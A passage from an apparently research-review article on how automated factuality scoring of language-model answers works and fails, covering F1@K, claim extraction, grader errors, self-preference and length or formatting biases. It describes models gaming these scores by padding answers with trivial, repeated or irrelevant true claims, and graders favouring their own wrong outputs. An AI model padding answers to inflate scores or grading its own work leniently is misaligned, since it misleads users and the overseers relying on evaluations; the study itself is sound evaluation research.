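The grader with the encyclopedia article accepted two of the four claims about Hanna Lorenz, so S = 2 and T = 4. With K set to 5, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1@5 is 0.44. If the grader had also accepted the true claim about the cello, F1@5 would have been 0.67. If the model had instead added that Lorenz was a botanist, that botanists study plants, and that Graz is in Austria, and the grader had accepted all three, S would have been 5 and T would have been 7. Precision would then have been 0.71, recall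 1 and F1@5 0.83. This padding raises the score more than correcting the grader's mistake does.

A little algebra shows how strong this incentive is. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

Adding a claim that the grader will accept with probability p raises the expected score if p is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current F1@K. An answer that scores 0.37 gains from any new claim with more than about a 19% chance of acceptance. Under precision alone, a new claim helps only if its chance of acceptance is higher than the answer's current precision. Roughly the same condition applies to F1@K once S reaches K, because recall can no longer rise.

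The choice of K therefore determines how much the score favours long answers. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested in a domain, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of K while comparing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions of it trained by five methods. For the same biographies, the original model scored 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. The order of the models hardly changed, but raising K from 20 to 23 made one method's small gain statistically insignificant.

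Scores can differ more with other values of the target, K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the same comparison (92.8) but scored only 73.5 with K at 64.

### What extraction changes

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose three criteria for extracted claims. Entailment requires that the claims be true if the original text is. Coverage requires that they include all the verifiable information in the text and leave out anything unverifiable. Decontextualization requires that each claim keep enough context for the fact-checker to reach the right verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson do not require claims to be as small as possible, because splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, "California banned plastic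 bags" could yield "California exists".

They applied the first two criteria to 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for both extraction and scoring. Their own method, Claimify, skips any sentence whose meaning remains ambiguous in context. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Claims entailed by the text | Verifiable details included | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
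| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 |
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |

SAFE and VeriScore fail in opposite ways. SAFE sends most of the opinions and vague remarks to the grader, which may then reject them for lack of evidence. VeriScore leaves out 44% of the checkable details, so those details don't affect the answer's score, whether they are true or false.

Extracted claims can lose detail even when the original text entails nearly all of them. "Lorenz won the Keller Medal in 1958" entails "Lorenz won the Keller Medal", so an extractor that drops the year passes the entailment test. If the year was wrong, the grader then accepts a claim that no longer contains the error. Dropping "probably" instead makes a claim stronger than the original, and some pipelines require the extractor to remove hedges. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models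 write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked samples of the claims. They prompted the extractor to avoid opinion and hedging, so "probably studied in Vienna" has to become a flat statement or be left out.

Splitting an answer into claims can also lose a connection between facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A grader could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation.

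Missing context can change a verdict even when a claim looks complete. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a text reports that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find that he opposes healthcare regulation, and the grader would then reject the claim even though the original text was accurate. To measure such cases, the researchers wrote a version of each claim that included all its context, retrieved evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts.

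With Google results, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extraction method. Between 6.5% and 7.4% passed only in the shorter version, and 4.5% to 5.9% passed only with the added context. The errors include both false acceptances and false rejections, with slightly more false acceptances. Some of the differences may come from the searches returning different pages rather than from the context itself.

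The opposite problem is a false paragraph made of true claims. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models for biographies of people who share a name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football coach, so Wikipedia supports each claim and the biography gets a FActScore of 100%. Chiang and Lee instead group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and check them all against one person's page. For the open models that mixed people up, this method gave scores 8% to 16% lower than FActScore did.

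Extraction works well on simpler material. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from biographies and from texts about science and geography. One claim misstated the original and 13 needed more context. But even accurate lists can change from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, VeriScore returned identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

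### True claims without support

FActScore counts a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia does not mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from a search-based system and attributed 7 to missing information on the page. One of these was a statement that an actor had donated to charities. VeriScore uses a wider range of sources but applies a similar rule. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category.

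That decision can change the score greatly. In *LLMpedia*, the grader checked claims from GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers. It marked 68.4% of them as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as having insufficient evidence. The articles are 68% accurate if the claims with insufficient evidence count as errors, and about 98% accurate if those claims are left out. The first figure is probably too low, but the second is probably too high because an article written from memory may contain inventions that no page contradicts.

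Amatya and colleagues took biography claims that VeriScore had checked against web search and used the same grader to check them again against each subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for the models that gave long answers, including a drop from 0.35 to 0.14 for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported almost every claim that Wikipedia did. Two trained models that had scored slightly below the untrained one now scored above it.

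An earlier result from Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, appears to conflict with this. They replaced SAFE's Google search with retrieval from Wikipedia and reported very little change. Their counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. But counts can correlate this strongly even when their average falls a lot. Huang and Chen also searched Wikipedia generally and used questions on many topics, whereas Amatya's second check used one person's article.

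A grader can also reject a true claim even when it has the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated this failure from poor retrieval by giving a 9-billion-parameter grader small collections of passages that human annotators had selected. A single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still marked 34 claims as lacking enough information although annotators had judged them true or false, and the grader had all the evidence for 33 of them. The grader declined to decide on 15 of those 33. It gave definite verdicts on the other 18, but an automatic consistency check overturned them.

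Those safeguards can cause the error they are meant to prevent. One claim in the study was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The grader correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but it entered the verdict "supported". The program found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". When the researchers replaced the small collections with the full sources, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Retrieval is therefore a serious problem, but better retrieval would not remove the grader's own errors.

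The 300-claim audit by Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore's grader was wrong more often when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. They sampled 50 claims from each of six models, balanced between accepted and rejected ones. Two of them labelled the claims using only the retrieved evidence, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where both gave the same label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Because the annotators could not search or use their own knowledge, the wrong rejections occurred where the grader failed to recognize support in the retrieved evidence. These errors don't include any true claims rejected because the search found nothing.

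In the untrained model's biographies, VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 of 27.6 claims, or 43%. If 97% of those acceptances and 65% of the rejections were right, as in the audit, the evidence would support about 17 claims, or 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit mixed biographies with other answers, and its 97% and 65% leave out claims on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, while VeriScore agreed with their shared labels on 84%.

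Some graders err towards acceptance. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the grader with Wikipedia passages, most of its errors came from wrongly accepting claims, and it estimated ChatGPT's own FActScore at 65%, while human graders put it at 58%. Without the passages, its estimate was 90%. A more lenient grader can hide gaps in the evidence by accepting claims that the passages do not support, but it also accepts false claims.

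### Credit for true but irrelevant claims

Between 8% and 15% of the facts in Min's biographies were irrelevant. The hand-labelled version counted these facts in the total but not as supported, so they lowered the score. The automatic version only checks whether a fact is true, so an irrelevant fact can raise the score.

VeriScore can be exploited in the same way. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model in Amatya's comparison replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on a reward close to precision, S / (T + 1). Among models that answered at length, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant. Filtering out such claims with another language model lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general factual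 questions.

In the human audit, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the falls in precision overstate the problem. Song and colleagues found a similar fault in SAFE's relevance check, which removes verifiable claims. A strict relevance filter reduces the credit for padding but also denies credit to useful detail.

Padding can be on topic. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write trivial facts about a topic, such as that a footballer plays football, or to repeat easy facts in different words. The table gives average precision on biographies, in percent.

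| Score | Ordinary answers | Trivial facts | Repeated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| FActScore with CORE | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| SAFE with CORE | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82.2% after training to write trivial facts.

CORE is a filter between extraction and verification. If one claim implies another, CORE keeps only one, so "was a pilot" adds nothing to "was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11". To choose between them, it estimates how surprising each claim would be to someone who knows only platitudes such as "this person exists". The weight of a claim c is the smallest value of −log P(c | h) over all the platitudes h. A claim that follows from a platitude has a probability near 1, so its weight is near 0 and the filter drops it. An answer therefore gains nothing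 from trivial or repeated facts. Surprising facts about the wrong subject can still pass, so CORE also needs a relevance check.

### Which answers gain and which lose

The CORE experiment shows directly that padding and generic statements raise scores, because it kept the type of biography the same and varied the style of writing. The effect of the subject is harder to isolate. In Min's hand-labelled data, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-documented people to 16% for the most obscure. Models have less information about obscure people and make more real errors about them, but Wikipedia also has less evidence to confirm the models' correct claims. Amatya's second check shows that thinner evidence alone can cause a grader to reject many claims that have support elsewhere. This suggests that a true claim about an obscure person is more likely to be rejected than a true claim about a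 famous one, but measuring the gap would require claims about both that people had independently confirmed to be true.

The penalty for obscurity also depends on whether a benchmark includes obscure subjects. Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of the subjects that models chose to write about in *LLMpedia*. A benchmark built from Wikipedia pages excludes the rest, so it measures models only on the subjects that are easiest to check.

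VeriScore requires the evidence to support every part of a claim, which makes specific claims more likely to fail even when they are true. If each part independently had a 90% chance of appearing in the search results, a true claim with one part would pass 90% of the time and a true claim with four parts would pass 66% of the time. Splitting the claim would help only if each part then received its own evidence, a hypothesis that *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tests.

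Song's reading of 80 claims from longer explanations fits this account. The search results usually didn't contradict the unsupported claims, but they failed to mention some part of the claim or to connect its parts. One claim was that people in Japan encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no result mentioned both the period and the stuffed tigers. The researchers did not compare true claims that differed only in how specific they were, so the size of the penalty for specificity is unknown.

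Judging from how extraction works, careful qualification probably puts a model at a disadvantage. If the extractor removes "probably", a wrong guess is penalized as much as a wrong assertion. If it skips the hedged sentence, a correct guess gets no credit and the answer has one fewer claim counted towards K. A model that states the same guess without a hedge gets full credit whenever the grader accepts it.

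## Errors that graders share with the models they grade

A grader that relies on its own memory tends to accept falsehoods it would have written itself. Suppose many web pages give the wrong year, 1958, for Hanna Lorenz's medal, and both the policy and the grader learned the date from them. The policy writes 1958 and the grader accepts it. A grader from another company, trained on the same pages, would probably accept it too.

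Researchers usually discuss these shared errors as self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own answers. The term covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Mechanisms behind self-preference

One mechanism is self-recognition. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own text from text by people and other models. Among fine-tuned models, preference for their own text rose in line with the ability to recognize it.

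A label can have a similar effect even when the grader doesn't recognise its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models grade sets of story constraints. Models had picked each set from a shared pool, so the sets contained none of the picker's own wording. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Regardless of which model had picked a set, labelling it as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it. Developers can avoid this effect by not telling the grader which model produced the work.

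A grader may also favour familiar wording. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for text the model wrote itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that graders gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, even when the prompt did not identify the author. Such a grader would also favour another author's text if the wording were similar to its own.

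Family bias is a grader's preference for models from the same developer or product line, which often share its training data and design. A grader that overrates a related model does not necessarily have this bias, because unrelated graders may overrate that model too. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared twelve graders' scores for medical chat answers with the majority verdict of five large graders, after adjusting for each grader's general leniency. Gemma 3 27B overrated the smaller Gemma 3 4B by 4.4 points out of 100, but the unrelated Qwen 3 30B overrated the same model by 4.9 points.

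The last mechanism is a shared false belief, a falsehood that the policy tends to write and the grader tends to accept. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates the two failures involved, which are failing to generate a fact (such as naming London as the capital of France) and failing to verify one (such as accepting "The capital of France is London").

For factual claims, shared beliefs are probably the most important of these mechanisms. An answer such as "1958" has almost no style for a grader to recognize or find familiar. Splitting a longer answer into claims also removes much of its original wording, but it leaves a wrong date in place. A grader that shares the mistaken belief would accept that date from any author, including a person, so hiding the author's name doesn't help. The risk is greatest when a model grades its own answers during training, because the policy and the grader then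 start with the same beliefs.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would have been a misleading measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

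They used answers from 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and from 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a platform for sharing models. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

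Shared origins explain some of the agreement. On HuggingFace, with other characteristics held fixed, agreement was 6.6 points higher between models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher between models with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more. Accurate models from different companies can therefore share more errors than less accurate models from the same company.

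Some wrong options are more plausible than others, however, so even independent models will agree more often than random choice would predict. If 80% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two, two independent models that miss it will agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). The 60% agreement on Helm therefore doesn't prove that any particular pair of models is connected. For grading, though, a falsehood that misleads most models is just as dangerous as one that two models learned from the same source.

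### Why weaker models gain and stronger ones lose

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Under this key, a model gains a point whenever it gives the same wrong answer as the grader and loses a point whenever it is right and the grader is wrong. The inflation of its score is therefore

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, grader wrong).

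In the invented example below, the grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the grader and the model it grades are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time if they are unrelated and three quarters of the time if they are related.

| Model graded | Right where the grader is right | Right where the grader is wrong | Same wrong answer | True score | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
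| Weaker, unrelated | 56 | 4 | 8 | 60 | 64 |
| Weaker, related | 56 | 4 | 12 | 60 | 68 |
| Stronger, unrelated | 78 | 12 | 4 | 90 | 82 |
| Perfect | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

A weaker model is seldom right where the grader is wrong, so it loses few points to the grader's errors, and it gains points wherever it makes the same errors. A model related to the grader shares more of those errors and gains more. The stronger model loses 12 points for correct answers where the grader is wrong and regains 4 for shared errors. Its true lead of 30 points over the grader's weaker relative shrinks to 14. An exact copy of the grader would score 100, and the perfect model scores 80.

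Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Each grader tended to inflate the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those with the same developer or architecture, and to understate the scores of more accurate ones. Their set-up probably exaggerates the problem, because a grader can sometimes recognize a correct answer to a question it would have answered wrongly itself.

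### Similarity to the grader

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) selected 8,707 difficult questions that make sense with or without answer options. Each model answered them once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader. The graders then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

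The similarity measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected if the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If they agree on 76% of the questions, κ is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

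Across nine graders and 39 models, the correlation between a model's similarity to the grader and the score the grader gave it averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

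The 0.84 correlation overstates the bias, because accurate models tend to resemble capable graders and also deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of both similarity and score that accuracy predicts. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for every grader. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest value, and three graders with 8 to 27 billion parameters had the highest. The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the graders marked free text.

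In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure shared errors that difficult questions and tempting options don't explain. Their first measure counts joint failures beyond what the difficulty of each question predicts. If two models each fail 5% of questions at some level of difficulty, they would both fail 0.25% of them if their errors were independent. If both fail the same 2%, the excess is 1.75 percentage points. The measure gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. Their second measure counts how often models choose the same wrong option, beyond what that option's popularity among the other models predicts.

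Among 18 models, many pairs, including pairs from different companies, still shared significantly more errors than these baselines predict. Kuai and colleagues then tested whether three graders were more likely to be wrong when they accepted answers from models whose errors resembled their own. The rank correlations were 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures on new multiple-choice questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on mathematics problems.

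Model accuracy may account for part of these correlations, so they are weaker evidence than they look. An accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if it comes from a weak model, even when the grader treats all models alike. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 10% are wrong for a model that is right half the time. Weak models can also have more excess joint failures. On the mathematics problems, the first measure's correlation was significant at only one of the six weightings the researchers tried.

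### Separating merit from bias

A grader that prefers its own answers may be right, and researchers can tell only if they know which answers are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven graders compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, coding and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The graders did not see which model had written each answer. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the researchers could check whether the grader had chosen it.

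When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answers over another model's on MMLU and the coding problems, they were right 81% to 89% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own MMLU answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 73% of the time.

Both results can hold because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a model grades its own answers against an opponent's on 100 questions, and only the model is right on 85 of them and only the opponent on the other 15. If the model chooses its own answer on 80 of the 85 and 11 of the 15, then 88% of its choices in its own favour are correct, but it still chooses its own wrong answer on 73% of the questions the opponent got right.

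Even that 73% does not show that the grader favours itself. The questions that Qwen2.5-72B answered wrongly are hard for it, so it might have chosen anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the correct answer the same.

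The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the grader gave to choosing the wrong answer on MMLU and on a test of truthfulness. The middle column is the first column minus the difference that the study reports.

| Grader and test | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
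| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 37.6 | 28.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 38.4 | 26.7 | 11.7 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured across their experiments to poor grading of hard questions, regardless of who wrote the answer. The remainder is concentrated in some models and tasks, including the larger models on MMLU. Results were consistent when the researchers used only replacement responses that gave the same wrong answer as the grader, so something other than the false belief itself, such as the wording or the reasoning around the answer, seems to contribute to the remainder.

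For factual grading, however, the middle column matters as much as the difference. Qwen2.5-72B gave a 43% probability to choosing another model's falsehood over the truth. It may share some of these errors, and the subtraction removes them from the measured self-preference. A grader can therefore have no self-preference and still accept many false claims.

Graders that judge one answer at a time also favour their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared how often graders accepted wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each grader was and how readily graders in general believed each model, it found that every grader was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. Shared blind spots or style could produce this result.

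Pombal and colleagues found a more extreme case when graders predicted whether programs would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the tests. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark the test as passed if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had. They checked whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot, and the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of four difficulty bands. A model that misreads a problem while writing a program may misread it the same way while checking the program, even if it doesn't recognize the code as its own.

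When no answer key exists, some researchers use other models' verdicts instead. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference against the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. This can expose a preference peculiar to one grader. But if all three models share the grader's false belief, the method counts the grader's resulting false acceptances as correct.

### Three votes, and how much they add

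Suppose three graders each make errors on 10% of answers, and a majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two graders err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

If three graders each misjudge 10% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote has an error rate of 2.8%. If all three err on the same answers, the majority's error rate is 10%, so the second and third graders do not reduce the error rate.

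Real graders fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A grader makes much the same decision when it checks a claim against evidence. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 sentence pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, compared with the 0.94 or higher that Yang and colleagues measured for repeated votes by a single grader.

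A correlation of 0.39 can double the error rate of the three-grader vote. Suppose the graders all give the same verdict on a random 39% of answers and err independently on the rest, with each grader wrong 10% of the time in both groups. The majority is then wrong on 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 2.8% = 5.6% of answers, compared with 2.8% if all errors were independent. Unanimous errors rise from 0.1% of answers to about 4%. Other patterns with the same correlation would give somewhat different numbers.

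Kohli summarizes the loss as a number of effective votes. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 provide 2.2 effective votes, and even an unlimited number would provide only about 2.6. The nine models' majority agreed with people on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), but could have reached about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% predicted for independent errors. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, but even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.7 effective votes.

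Choosing graders from different companies helped little. The correlation averaged 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used model graders to check labels for online shopping, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, but its 21 graders still provided only about 2.6 effective votes. Pombal and colleagues found, however, that a panel can dilute one member's preference for its own answers.

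Graders with different designs can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model graders with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Both kinds rated essays, dialogues and other writing against written criteria. On the items where a decision model called Jev made its 84 most confident errors, three language models repeated Jev's error in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

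These were mostly judgements of quality, and people often disagreed about them. Among items that several people had rated, the raters were split on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Some of the shared errors may also have occurred because the written criteria left out conventions that the human raters followed. Factual graders could share errors for a similar reason. If a search returns the encyclopedia article on Lorenz but not the private letter, three strict graders that read only the article will all reject the true claim about the cello, even if they have no false beliefs in common.

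## Length, formatting, citations and language

Graders can also respond to how an answer is presented. Suppose one model answers the question about Hanna Lorenz's medal with "1958", which is false, and another gives the same year in a list with a journal reference. If a grader rejects the first answer and accepts the second, the presentation has changed its verdict. Researchers test for such effects by holding the factual content fixed, changing one feature, and measuring how often the verdict changes.

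A correlation between length and score can't replace this test, because longer answers may contain more correct facts. Suppose a grader that never errs grades 100 long answers, 70 of them true, and 100 short answers, 50 of them true. Its verdicts correlate with length at 0.20, although length has no influence on them. A second grader accepts 60 answers from each group, so its verdicts don't correlate with length, but it must have rejected at least 10 true long answers and accepted at least 10 false short ones.

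### Edited answers in JudgeBiasBench

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, applied the test to twelve possible biases in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. For features of style, they took pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. A language model then removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, so a grader that follows the feature will choose wrongly. They report

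flip rate = (pairs judged rightly before the edit and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged rightly before the edit).

The table gives flip rates in percent for eight of the 18 graders, on about 300 to 380 pairs per feature. Prometheus is a model fine-tuned for grading, and Skywork is a reward model, which returns only a score.

| Grader | Length | Formatting | Cited authorities | Specific detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
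| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 45.5 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 7.9 |

The larger general-purpose models from 2025 flipped their verdicts much less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo, especially on cited authorities and specific detail. Length and formatting still changed more than a tenth of their verdicts. Some flips would occur without any edit because verdicts vary between runs, and the formula doesn't correct for this. But Claude-3.7-Sonnet flipped on only 1.7% of the pairs that tested specific detail, so noise alone probably doesn't explain its 22.1% flip rate on formatting.

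The benchmark measures general preference, and the better answer in a pair may only be more helpful or complete, so such results may not carry over to factual verdicts. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers told graders that most people favoured the wrong answer. Models trained to reason resisted this better than ordinary models on factual questions, but the two groups resisted it about equally well on preference questions.

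The flip rates may also be too low. Zhou, Huang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro recheck the edited pairs and kept only those on which it still agreed with the human choice. This filter removes edits that changed which answer was really better, but it may also remove the edits most likely to mislead a grader.

### Length and detail

In an early test of length, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to lengthen the worse of two answers to factual questions, then asked graders to compare the pair again. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) added a control for completeness. Five graders compared 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added words but no facts. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the grader preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one, with ties allowed.

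Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred longer answers padded with filler. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12, a difference of six pairs). All five graders could recognize missing content. In another 25 pairs, each with a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length, they chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. These are again general preferences, and the samples are small.

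Norman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They correlated the length difference between two MT-Bench answers with the verdicts of 21 graders, including models released in early 2026. Every correlation was below 0.011, with Llama 3.3 70B at 0.0011 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.0025. They suggest that length bias has shrunk greatly since studies from 2023, but warn that they used only one grading prompt. They also switched off written reasoning in models that normally reason before answering.

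The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can offset or hide a preference for length. Norman found that length hardly predicted verdicts on that benchmark, but this doesn't rule out the preference for filler that Soumik found with content held fixed.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on a task closer to factual grading, choosing a correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. A language model made solutions verbose by rewriting them at two to three times the length with the same final answer. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. The gap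 was largest for one from AllenAI, which chose correctly 56.2% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. A developer therefore can't assume the direction of a grader's length bias.

Detail can mislead a grader even when it has little to do with length. In JudgeBiasBench, adding numbers and technical terms to the worse answer changed few verdicts from the strongest graders but more than two thirds of Prometheus's. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that graders comparing answers about images favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% on a benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers resampled the pairs to raise this share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A benchmark in which the more detailed answer is usually right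 can therefore overstate how well such a grader recognises correct answers.

### Headings and lists

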